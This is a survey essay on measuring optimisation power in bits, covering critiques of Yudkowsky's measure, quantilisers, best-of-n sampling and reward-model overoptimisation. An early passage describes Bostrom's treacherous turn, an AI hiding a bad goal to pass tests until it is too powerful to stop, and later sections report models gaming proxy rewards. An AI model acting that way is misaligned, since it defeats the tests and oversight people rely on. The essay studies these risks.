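A more powerful AI doesn't make up the shortfall, just as a working motor didn't help the delivery robot whose ranking was chosen at random. If the makers set fifteen values and leave five to chance, making the AI a thousand times better at achieving its goals adds about 10 bits of power but doesn't change those five values. The chance of a good outcome stays at 1 in 32, though a bad outcome may now be harder to reverse.

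The AI's abilities could help if its goal were to find out what people want and do it. Yudkowsky describes a safe genie as one that you can tell to do what you should wish for. The makers of such an AI wouldn't need to list the twenty values, because the AI could discover them. They would still have to give it this goal and not a similar one, such as making people say they are satisfied. Later formal work addresses how precisely they would need to specify the goal.

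Testing is another way to select. If every good AI passes a test and half of the bad ones do, a pass doubles the odds that an AI is good. Passing twenty independent tests of this kind would raise the odds from one in a million to about even. But Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that an AI with a bad goal would have reason to behave well until it was too powerful to stop, and he calls the switch that follows a treacherous turn. If bad AIs pass as often as good ones, the test provides no bits, however many times the makers repeat it. This worry is strongest for an AI that plans far ahead, recognises when it is being tested and can keep hiding its goal. A test can still screen out bad AIs that lack one of these abilities.

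### From possible minds to probable ones

We can't infer which goals are likely from orthogonality or from Yudkowsky's map of minds, because knowing that something exists in an enormous space gives us very little information about how common it is. If only one mind in 2¹⁰⁰ had a certain goal, an astronomical number of minds would still have it in a space of 2 to the power of a trillion. Even if we knew exactly what share of possible minds had the goal, we would still need to know how people pick minds from the space, since they don't pick at random.

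Bostrom says in a footnote that orthogonality makes almost any combination of goal and intelligence logically possible, but that this doesn't mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent AI a particular goal. He also says we can partly predict an AI's behaviour from what its designers want it to do, if they are competent. Gallow also suggests that training might make an AI more likely to want to do its task than to want any of the countless other things it could want.

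Bostrom's case for pessimism therefore also depends on the claim that simple goals are easier to build. He thinks it is probably easier to make an AI whose only goal is to calculate pi than one that values human welfare. This is plausible if programmers have to write the goal by hand, since pi has a short definition and welfare doesn't. It is less clear if the AI learns its goals from examples, because the easiest goal to learn may not be the one with the shortest definition.

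Yudkowsky's estimates also depended on the process that produces a mind. In a reply to readers of *Value is Fragile*, he gave an evolved alien species a high probability of having something like pleasure and pain, and a medium probability of having a human-like desire for novelty. For a paperclip-maximising AI that emerged from self-improving code, or that careless programmers had built, he lowered these to medium and low respectively. The space of possible minds is the same for aliens and AIs, so the differences in his estimates must come from how each mind arises.

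Hanson asked whether, on Yudkowsky's view, the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human values. Yudkowsky replied that people judge the path evolution took by the values it gave them, so they naturally approve of where it led. This is like drawing a lottery ticket and then declaring its number the winner. An AI built today differs because people have already fixed the target its makers have to hit.

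The defenders' main answer is that, even if nobody draws goals at random, something has to account for an AI having a good one. Yudkowsky compared optimists to someone who keeps finding new reasons why a lottery ticket will win, despite a big space of possibilities, a small target and poor aim. In *Value is Fragile* he says that valuable things appear because a goal system that values them acts to create them, so if that system disappears, nothing remains to steer towards a good future.

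The answer is correct as far as it goes. If half the systems that developers build would turn out well, their methods must already supply about 19 bits that coin tosses wouldn't. But this doesn't tell us that the methods supply less than that, so it can't by itself justify a low prior. (Philosophers and AI researchers later argued at length over whether counting possible goals can fill the gap.)

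Selecting for human values also doesn't require anyone to be able to write them down. Bostrom discusses making a digital mind by copying a human brain in fine detail. Such a mind might inherit the person's motivations as a whole, including boredom and sympathy, without anyone having listed them. But he warns that the copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt them.

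## Choosing the baseline and the scale of the measure (2012–2025)

The measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* requires its user to choose a default distribution, and it depends only on how the outcomes are ranked. If the best outcome becomes a thousand times better than the second-best, no score changes. Critics have questioned both features since 2012, and several have proposed replacements.

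### Gambles and gaps

One critic imagined a system facing eight equally likely states, worth 0 to 7 units of utility. By the 2008 measure, the best state scores 3 bits and the state worth 4 scores 1 bit. If the system had an equal chance of reaching either of these two states, and optimisation power behaved like entropy, we would average the two scores and add one bit for the uncertainty about which one we will get. That gives 3 bits, which can't be right, because reaching the best state for certain also scores 3 bits.

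Leaving out the extra bit gives the gamble 2 bits, the same score as reaching the second-best state for certain. Raising the value of the best state from 7 to ten trillion makes the gamble much better than the second-best state, and then raising the second-best state to ten trillion minus one makes the gamble much worse. Both options still score 2 bits after each change, because the order of the states hasn't changed. The critic also tried treating every possible gamble as a separate outcome. Reaching the best state for certain is then a single point in a continuous space, so its default probability is zero and its optimisation power is infinite.

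The default also caused problems. Suppose an agent prints a whole number and prefers smaller ones, so it prints 0. This scores about 33 bits if the printer has room for ten digits and about 66 if it has room for twenty, even though the agent does the same thing in both cases.

It is also unclear what the "equally likely" states are. A complete description of a final state includes whether the system exists in it. The default gives probabilities to worlds without the system, but the result we want to score is a world with it. We therefore have to decide which differences to ignore so that two different worlds count as the same outcome. This is easy when the outcome is a parcel at a door, but much harder when an AI changes most of the world, because there may be no world without the AI that is otherwise the same.

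Alex Altair suggested in 2012 that a measure should follow expected utility, the average utility weighted by probability. *Optimisation Measures* (2023) adapts his formula to a single action:

power = (expected utility with the action − default expected utility) / size of the default expected utility.

Raising expected utility from 10 to 11 scores 0.1. But if we add 90 to the utility of every outcome, the same action raises expected utility from 100 to 101 and scores 0.01, even though the agent would make the same choices on either scale. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent with reasonably consistent choices between gambles acts as if it maximises expected utility, but their theorem does not fix the unit or the zero of the scale, much as we can give a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

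### Systems that return to a target

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) looks at how a system responds to interference instead of how improbable its result is. Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any configuration in a large set, the basin of attraction, to a much smaller target set, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes whatever does the optimising. For example, a system of builders, timber and a building site tends towards a finished house, and if someone knocks down a wall, the builders put it up again.

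His simplest example is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess *x*, then repeatedly calculates the slope of (*x*² − 2)² and moves the guess a little way downhill. Someone can overwrite the guess while the program is running, and it will still finish at 1.41421. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. A satellite isn't an optimising system in this sense, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

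The definition deals with two puzzles from the researcher Daniel Filan. A bottle cap keeps water molecules inside a bottle, which is a small part of the space they could occupy. It seems absurd to call the cap an optimiser, and by Flint's definition it isn't one, because a molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to return. Filan also asked whether a person's liver is optimising for money, given that the person couldn't earn any without it. Flint answers that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, but that we can't always say which part does the optimising, just as we don't ask whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

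Flint's approach still needs a way to compare the sizes of sets. He says the universe is at most a very weak optimising system, because almost all its possible configurations already have close to maximum entropy, so the target set is hardly smaller than the basin. That conclusion depends on how we count configurations. The essay also gives no rule for how much smaller the target must be or where the basin ends. Flint says the square-root program can start from any number, but from −1 the printed code reaches minus the square root of two, from 0 it stops immediately, and from 100 it overshoots further with every step. The program is still an optimising system, but its basin is smaller than he claimed. According to *Defining optimization*, an undated introduction to the problem, researchers still have no accepted formal definition of an optimising system and tend to feel that they know one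 when they see it.

Flint also discusses retargetability, which is how easily someone could point a system at a different target. If a robot is programmed to get a ball to the bottom of a valley, flipping one sign in its code could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. No change that small would redirect a ball rolling on its own. A tree is in between, since growing leaves of another shape would require changing the DNA in all its cells. So a tiny part of a very powerful system can determine its target.

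### Utility as the length of a message

In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth, tried to connect utility directly to bits. An efficient code uses shorter messages for more probable outcomes, with log₂(1/*q*) bits for an outcome of probability *q*. Wentworth proposed choosing a code that gives the shortest messages to the outcomes an agent likes.

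To do this, give each outcome *x* a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility *u*(*x*). If *Z* is the sum of these powers over all outcomes, then *q*(*x*) = 2^*u*(*x*) / *Z*, and the message for *x* has length

log₂(1/*q*(*x*)) = log₂ *Z* − *u*(*x*).

The average message length over the outcomes that an action might produce is log₂ *Z* minus the action's expected utility. Since *Z* is the same for every action, the action with the highest expected utility also has the shortest average message. This average length is the cross-entropy between the distribution the action produces and the distribution *q*. It equals the entropy of the action's distribution plus that distribution's KL divergence from *q*, so an agent can lower it by making the world more predictable or by making it look more like *q*.

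Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Then *Z* is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, and the messages take 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits. Moving from the worst outcome to the best saves 2 bits. If we double the utilities to 0, 2 and 4, *Z* becomes 21 and the messages take 4.39, 2.39 and 0.39 bits, so the same move saves 4 bits. The agent's preferences are the same, but we have changed the unit of utility. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that the equivalence is exact but doesn't give a useful measure of optimisation power, because the bits are just relabelled units of utility.

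A commenter on Wentworth's post objected to the idea that optimising a system always makes it much shorter to describe. If it takes 100 bits to describe the world, and someone hates a random quarter of the possible states and likes the rest equally, then picking out one of the liked states still takes 99.58 bits. Even a perfect optimiser therefore narrows the possibilities by only 0.42 bits, which is also its power by the 2008 measure. But if each liked state is worth a million units more than each hated one, Wentworth's code saves a million bits. Only the 0.42-bit figure measures how much of the space the agent has ruled out.

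### Adding utilities to the 2008 measure

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* begins by scoring an action with the average power of the outcomes it might produce. An action with lower expected utility can score higher on this measure. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. An action that always produces the middle outcome scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. An action that produces the best outcome half the time and the worst half the time scores 0.79 bits, although its expected utility is 2 rather than 3.

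The post therefore tries to include the gaps between utilities. The 2008 measure asks how much of the default probability lies on outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The new version asks how much of the default expected utility comes from those outcomes, counting each outcome's utility from the worst one on the list. If *w* is the worst outcome, *p* is the default distribution and the agent achieves *x*, then

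power = −log₂ [sum of *p*(*y*)(*u*(*y*) − *u*(*w*)) over every *y* at least as good as *x* / the same sum over all outcomes].

Changing the unit or the zero of the utility scale doesn't affect this score, but adding an outcome that never happens can. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 1 and 10, and an agent achieves the best. Adding a fourth outcome that is worse than the other three and has a default probability of zero can change the agent's score.

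| Worst outcome on the list | Share from the best outcome | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nothing added) | 10/11 | 0.14 bits |
| −10 | 20/41 | 1.04 bits |
| −1,000 | 1,010/3,011 | 1.58 bits |

The agent's result is the same in every row. The post says that adding a terrible outcome can make the score arbitrarily low, but the score rises under the post's formula. As the added outcome gets worse, the gaps between the real outcomes matter less, and the score approaches log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, the value given by the 2008 measure.

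The formula also does not work for the example that motivated it. The post says that reaching the second-best of three outcomes should count for more when that outcome is almost as good as the best. But the formula always scores the second-best outcome zero, because the worst outcome contributes nothing to either sum.

Commenters suggested other reference points. Measuring utility from the default expected utility would mean dividing by zero, because the default would then have an expected utility of zero. One commenter recommended replacing bits with the number of standard deviations by which an action raises expected utility above the default. The same commenter also suggested a scale from 0 at the default to 1 at the maximum possible utility. Neither measure depends on the unit or zero point used for utility, but the first requires a finite standard deviation and the second requires utility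 to have a maximum.

### Six conditions that lead back to expected utility

The sequel, *Optimisation Measures*, sets out what a good measure should do. It has six precise conditions:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly.
- Changing the unit of utility doesn't change the score.
- Changing the zero of utility doesn't change the score.
- An action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero.
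- An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
- Tossing a coin between two actions scores the average of their two scores, and likewise for any other odds.

A seventh condition is informal. The measure should be interesting, and shouldn't do anything strange like reacting to an outcome that never happens.

The last of the six conditions means that each outcome has its own score and that an action's score is the average over the outcomes it might produce. The fifth means that these averages rank actions in the same order as expected utility does. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the outcomes' scores must then be their utilities with a different unit and zero. The fourth condition puts the zero at the default, so any measure that meets all six has the form

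power = (expected utility with the action − default expected utility) / some unit.

The unit might, for example, be the gap between two reference outcomes. This measure is usable, but it adds no information beyond expected utility. The post calls this an impossibility result, although its proof doesn't rule out a clever choice of unit that would satisfy the seventh condition. The post itself describes the result as only moderately strong evidence against such a unit.

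Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the last of the six conditions. His score is the KL divergence between the default distribution and the closest distribution whose expected utility is at least as high as the agent achieved. Wasted effort therefore doesn't raise the score. If the delivery robot knocks over every bin on its way to the right door, the closest distribution is one in which it delivers the parcel and leaves the bins alone. If an action lowers expected utility, the score is negative and based on the smallest change that would restore expected utility to the default level.

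This meets the first five conditions, but the score depends on which way round we calculate the divergence. As the post writes it, the average is taken over the default distribution. Making a fair coin land heads 75% of the time then scores 0.21 bits, and 99% scores 2.3. Making it land heads every time scores infinity, although the 2008 measure gives one bit. Averaging over the new distribution would also give one bit for certain heads. (The post says that other ways to measure the disturbance are possible.)

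### The taco and the two buttons

All these measures still need a default. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Garrett Baker objected that the more we know about an agent, the less surprising its results become. If we knew everything about it, we would expect exactly what it does, so it would seem to have no optimisation power.

Defenders replied that the measure depends on how surprised we would be if we believed that no optimiser was present, not on how surprised we actually are. If a robot tidies a room that had only a 1 in 2,048 chance of becoming tidy without it, the robot scores 11 bits, even if we were certain that it would succeed. Learning more about what happens without the robot can also raise the score. If we find that the chance was really 1 in 4,096, the score rises to 12 bits.

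Another commenter was not satisfied and imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but pressing the first seems to show vastly more optimisation power if the default covers all possible worlds. If the default is instead a finger landing on one of the buttons at random, the best world has a default probability of 1/2, so pressing its button scores only one bit.

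The commenter also noted that tacos are easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. A default that reflects this would assign more bits to getting a taco in the desert. But writing down such a default requires already knowing how hard it is to get a taco in each place, which is close to what we meant to measure. The commenter concluded that finding the right default is basically the whole problem.

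A related objection uses Yudkowsky's ride to the airport. The default is a car that turns at random, but the passenger expects the friend who is driving to reach the airport, whatever route he takes. To get the default, the passenger has to ignore that his friend has a destination but keep everything else he knows about the city. He can do this only if he has already decided which part of the world is the agent, so the measure can't be used to identify the agent.

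One way to set the baseline is to run an experiment. The experimenter sets up the same messy room twice, puts a robot in it only once, and compares the results. This works well here if the experimenter can repeat the test often enough to estimate small probabilities. Nobody can run the world once with a superintelligent AI and once without, so for the outcomes that most worry alignment researchers, the baseline has to come from a model or from judgement.

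### What one bit of observation can unlock

Wentworth also asked how much optimisation an agent can gain by observing one more bit. Here, bits measure how much control the agent has, so an agent that can bring about whichever of eight results it chooses has 3 bits of control.

In a simple case, one observed bit adds one bit of control. A lamp lights when the agent's switch and a second switch are in different positions, and the second switch is equally likely to be up or down. An agent that can't see the second switch has no control over the lamp, which is on half the time whatever the agent does. Seeing the second switch lets the agent choose whether the lamp is on or off.

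But one bit of observation sometimes adds far more control. Suppose a locked room contains a panel of 100 switches, and the agent has two keys. Only one key fits, and trying the wrong one jams the lock permanently. An agent that guesses gets 100 bits of control half the time and none the rest of the time, for an average of 50. If a label on the lock shows which key fits, the agent always gets 100 bits, so one bit of observation adds 50 bits of control. With 1,024 keys, guessing yields an average of only about 0.1 bits, and a 10-bit label raises this to 100.

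In the discussion of Wentworth's question, participants gave two informal arguments that, roughly speaking, one more observed bit can at most double an agent's control. First, an agent that can't observe a bit can guess it, and it will guess a fair bit correctly half the time. Second, a policy lists one action for each thing the agent might observe, so one more observed bit doubles the length of the list, which doubles the logarithm of the number of possible policies. The lamp shows that the rule can't be exact, because doubling zero doesn't give one.

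One participant proposed a harder case, a scrambling function whose output is unpredictable until the agent knows the last bit of the input. All the value then seems to come from the last bit. The reply was that an agent missing only that bit can prepare an action for each of the bit's two possible values, so the earlier bits had already brought it halfway.

The lock example is consistent with the limit on selection, which is that each bit can at most double the chance of a good outcome. The 10-bit label raises the agent's chance of getting into the room from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. It has such a large effect on the panel because the agent can already work the switches and knows which setting it wants. If people want one setting and the agent doesn't know which, the label still gets it into the room, but its chance of choosing correctly is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

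A short instruction can therefore direct a large amount of steering if the AI already has the rest of what it needs. A passenger who names one of 1,024 destinations supplies 10 bits. The driver might then pass forty junctions with three possible turns at each, which makes about 63 bits of choices that the passenger doesn't have to specify. The makers of an AI likewise have to supply only enough bits to select the right behaviour from what it can already do, which can be fewer than the AI exerts. A mistake in those few bits can misdirect all its power, as with the flipped sign in the robot's code.

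### Scoring behaviour against a goal

Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a different measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). It measures how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it has a certain goal than by assuming that every available action is equally likely.

The prediction has to allow for agents that pursue a goal imperfectly. The model agent therefore prefers actions that serve the goal, but otherwise acts as randomly as possible. A number β sets how strong this preference is. At β = 0 the model agent ignores the goal, and at very high values it almost always takes the best action. The measure uses whichever β predicts the real agent best. For a single decision, the score is

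average of log₂(probability the model gives the agent's action × number of available actions),

and scores add up over a series of decisions.

Suppose a robot reaches a fork in the road and its supposed goal is on the right. If it always turns right, the score is 1 bit. If it turns right four times in five, the score is 0.28 bits, and if it turns at random, the score is zero. Doubling the utilities doubled the bits in Wentworth's version, but here it leaves the score unchanged, because half the original β then gives the same predictions. The baseline is the same robot choosing at random, so we don't have to imagine the world without the robot. The measure also fits the intuition about the two buttons, since an agent that wants a taco and presses the taco button scores 1 bit, and so does an agent that wants the best possible world and presses the other button.

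Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argued in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either by watching how a system behaves or by looking for goals inside it. The fork in the road example gives one reason to take this seriously. An observer has to decide whether turning slowly and turning quickly count as separate actions, and that choice changes the score even though speed makes no difference to the goal.

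| Actions on the observer's list | Always turns right | Turns right four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| Left, right | 1.00 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Left, right slowly, right quickly | 0.58 bits | 0.06 bits |
| Left slowly, left quickly, right | 1.58 bits | 0.66 bits |

Continuous quantities cause the same difficulty. Suppose a machine cuts square plates with sides of up to one metre, and someone wants a plate with sides of half a metre or less. If every length is equally likely by default, the chance is 1/2 and success is worth one bit. If every area is equally likely, the chance is 1/4 and success is worth two bits. We can't use entropy to decide between them, because the entropy of a continuous quantity also depends on how we describe it. Relative entropy (KL divergence) doesn't have this problem, but someone has to choose the reference distribution it compares against.

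The dependence on the observer matters less when we compare two agents. The robot that always turns right scores higher than the less reliable one on all three lists, even though neither score means much unless we know which list the observer used.

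## Optimisation measured in trained models (2016–2026)

Developers can measure the baseline directly for a language model, which they can't do for the world as a whole. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. If developers keep a copy of the model from before they optimise it further, that copy gives them a default distribution they can calculate and sample from. This baseline only covers what the model writes, not what happens when someone acts on it.

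### A limit on harm

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used a baseline of this kind to limit the damage from a badly specified goal. An agent told only to maximise its profit on the stock market might crash the market. Taylor's alternative, which she presented at a workshop in 2016, is the quantiliser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantiliser starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction *q*, so with *q* = 1/10 it picks from the top 10%.

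Every action in the top fraction becomes 1/*q* times as likely as before, and every other action becomes impossible. If *p*(*a*) is the base probability of action *a* and *h*(*a*) is the harm it does, then

expected harm = sum of (*p*(*a*)/*q*) × *h*(*a*) over the top actions ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm under the base distribution.

The inequality holds because harm is never negative, so putting the discarded actions back can only increase the sum.

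With *q* = 1/1,024, each remaining action becomes 1,024 times as likely, which is 10 bits. If people making the same decision cause a disaster one time in ten million, the quantiliser causes one at most about one time in 9,800. The risk reaches this limit only if all the disastrous actions are in the top fraction. If harm is unrelated to the ranking, the risk doesn't change. If people cause a disaster one time in 500, the limit is greater than one, so it gives no guarantee. This applies the earlier bound on selection to bad outcomes, since each bit can at most double their probability.

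No other way of choosing actions gets more expected utility with the same guarantee. We don't know which actions are harmful, so the guarantee has to hold even if all the harm comes from a single action. This means no action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely. Within that limit, the best strategy is to make the top actions as likely as possible and drop the rest, which is what a quantiliser does.

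The guarantee assumes that an action's hidden effects can only be bad. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) considers the case where they can also be good. Suppose one rare action in the base distribution does enormous good that the utility function leaves out. A quantiliser that drops this action loses that benefit, which could be arbitrarily large. In this case, only copying the base distribution exactly gives any guarantee.

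MIRI also warned that quantilisers behave poorly when they make repeated decisions. If an agent makes ten decisions and picks from the best half each time, a particular sequence of actions can become 1,024 times as likely. If it uses *q* = 1/1,024 instead, the factor is 2¹⁰⁰.

The guarantee also depends on the quality of the base distribution. In the discussion of *Explained simply quantilizers*, one commenter suggested using a language model before any reinforcement learning (training that makes behaviour more likely if it earns a reward), but thought that this, though easy to build, would probably perform too poorly to be useful. Another commenter worried that a superintelligent AI could fill the top of the list by inventing thousands of trivial variations on a dangerous action. A quantiliser weights actions by probability rather than counting them, so all the variations together have only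 as much probability as the base distribution gives them.

### Picking the best of *n*

Developers already use a simpler method called best-of-*n* sampling. The model writes *n* responses to the same prompt, and developers keep the one that scores highest on a proxy. The proxy is usually a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer.

Best-of-*n* limits harm in a similar way. It can pick a harmful response only if at least one of the *n* samples is harmful, and the chance of that is at most *n* times the chance for a single sample. Best-of-1,024 therefore has the same limit as a quantiliser with *q* = 1/1,024, but it selects less strictly. On average, about one in 1,025 of the base model's responses would score higher than the one best-of-1,024 picks, compared with one in 2,048 for the quantiliser.

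We can calculate how far best-of-*n* moves the model from its baseline. Let *u* be the share of the base model's responses that a given response beats. Picking the best of *n* makes that response *n* × *u*ⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the responses that best-of-*n* picks gives the KL divergence:

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* nats.

| *n* | KL in nats | KL in bits | log₂ *n* |
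|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 2 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.58 | 6 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 8.56 | 10 |

For large *n*, the KL divergence is about 1.44 bits less than log₂ *n*, because the best of *n* responses sometimes isn't especially good.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many researchers had treated as exact, is an upper bound on the KL divergence. It is exact only if the model never writes the same response twice and no two responses get the same score. In other cases it can be far too high. Suppose a model can give only two responses, each with probability 1/2. However many samples we take, the better response can at most double in probability, so the true KL divergence never exceeds one bit, while the formula gives 8.56 bits for *n* = 1,024.

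The error is at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ nats, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely response. If *n* is 64 and no response has a probability above one in a million, the error is less than 0.01 nats. Long responses usually meet this condition easily. But if the prompt asks for a single word, the model may keep giving the same answer, and the formula can give a value that is far too high.

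### Where more optimisation starts to do harm

Researchers had often seen that optimising a reward model too hard makes responses worse, but measuring the effect carefully would have required many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

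The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence in nats, the curves that fitted best were

gold score with best-of-*n* = *d*(α − β*d*),

gold score with reinforcement learning = *d*(α − β log *d*).

Here α describes how much optimisation helps at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. Both depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at 6.25 nats, equivalent to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses, and would lose all its gain by 25 nats. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at *d* = *e*^(α/β − 1). In reinforcement learning, larger proxies had a smaller β but almost the same α, so their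 curves peak later.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* curve using data up to *n* = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then successfully used it to predict the results up to *n* = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Moderate optimisation of an imperfect proxy was therefore useful in this setting, and a later theorem shows that it can help even when the proxy is poor.

The results are less encouraging for bits as a general measure of optimisation. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* to produce the same improvement or the same overoptimisation. A model can change its wording in ways that don't affect its score from any reward model, which adds KL divergence without any improvement. A very small but well-chosen change can also have a large effect. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is useful for predicting the results of one method but shouldn't be used to compare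 methods.

In one example, the model has to say what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 responses, the one that a proxy with 12 million parameters ranked highest was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, so a single prompt may not follow them. Most people would prefer the sponge to the pothole, which shows that the gold model is an imperfect substitute for human judgement. The experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, not any gap between the gold model and what people want.

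Gao and colleagues think the gold score fell mainly because optimisation produced responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped being useful. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise followed bell curves with equal variance, the gold score would still rise, by half as much as the proxy score, however far the optimisation went.

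Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied these methods using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold model. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results too, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve.

### When a KL penalty fails

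Developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward, in the hope of keeping the model close to responses that the proxy can judge accurately. In the 2022 experiment, this penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that it can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not exponentially rare. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.)

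If the proxy reward is true quality plus an error, a model can earn a high average reward by behaving normally nearly all the time and occasionally giving a response with an enormous error. For example, the default probability of an error above *t* might be 1/*t*³ if errors are heavy-tailed, or *e*⁻ᵗ if they are light-tailed. In either case, raising that probability to 10/*t* adds at least about 10 to the model's average proxy reward.

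| Size of error, *t* | New probability | KL if heavy-tailed | KL if light-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.22 bits | 14.3 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0004 bits | 14.4 bits |

If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, the model can get the same gain in measured reward with less and less KL divergence by relying on rarer and more extreme errors. It can get a larger gain the same way, so no fixed KL penalty rules this out. As the KL divergence approaches zero, true quality returns to the base model's level, provided that true quality is light-tailed.

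The first row also shows why a limit on KL divergence is weaker than a quantiliser's guarantee. Responses with errors above 1,000 have become ten million times as likely, but the KL divergence is only about a fifth of a bit, because it is an average over everything the model writes. A quantiliser with *q* = 1/1,024 could make these responses at most 1,024 times as likely. This would limit the harm but wouldn't make the quantiliser's responses good. If errors are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail than quality does, nearly all the highest-scoring responses score highly because of error, and their average quality is close to that of the base model.

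Kwa and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty can make average quality as high as we like.

They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores were mostly close to a bell curve, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high scores. Producing the best of these strings 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They couldn't search every possible string, so more extreme errors might exist.

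This suggests that heavy tails are a risk for future reward models but probably don't explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely cause is that errors depend on quality, so responses with a large positive error tend to be worse. Even with heavy tails, they prove only that these bad strategies exist, and training might not find them.

### How much data supports how many bits

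Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they couldn't find a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. If people compare *M* pairs of responses and the KL divergence is at most *K* nats, the gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log *M* and *K*).

In their model, the quality of each response is an independent draw from a bell curve. The best of *n* draws is typically about √(2 log *n*) standard deviations above average, and log *n* is close to *K*, the KL divergence of best-of-*n*, so the gain grows with √*K*. The amount of data also limits the gain, because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses. Even with perfect labels, we learn nothing about the other responses, so we can't expect to do better than the best of those 2*M*.

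With 300,000 comparisons, all relevant to the prompt, this second limit is about 5.2 standard deviations. Collecting 100 times as much data raises it only to about 6.0. Each doubling of the data adds about one bit to the optimisation the data can support. Beyond that amount, extra KL divergence can't raise the limit and may lead to overoptimisation.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold score reached, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*.

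The evidence that returns diminish very quickly is therefore strong, but the evidence for the square root is weaker, since log *M* alone explained 99.0%. With realistic noise added to the labels, log *M* fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log *M*) did, while √(log *M*) fitted the two larger proxies better.

The prompts were the opening messages of chats, including some about code and mathematics, and the model did not have to act on anything it wrote. The experiment doesn't cover AI agents that work for hours and can change their own situation. Gao and colleagues had already warned that their curves might not hold for systems capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

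### How many bits a hard task needs

Choosing the best of 60,000 responses is a shift of only about 14 bits. A hard task may need far more, and participants in one forum discussion disagreed about whether that matters. They were considering an AI that proposes plans, few of which are safe and useful. The more optimistic participant pointed out that finding a good plan takes about 7 bits if 1% of plans are good and about 33 bits if one in ten billion is. The difference didn't seem fundamental to this participant, because anyone who can tell good plans from bad ones can train an AI to produce more of the good ones.

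A critic replied that this could take far too long. If people need ten hours to judge a plan, judging 100 million plans would take them over 100,000 years, and finding a one-in-ten-billion plan would take about a hundred times as long. The optimist answered that the AI could learn before any good plan appeared, because people could tell it which of two bad plans was better or which part of a plan was wrong. Researchers had trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two attempts looked more like one.

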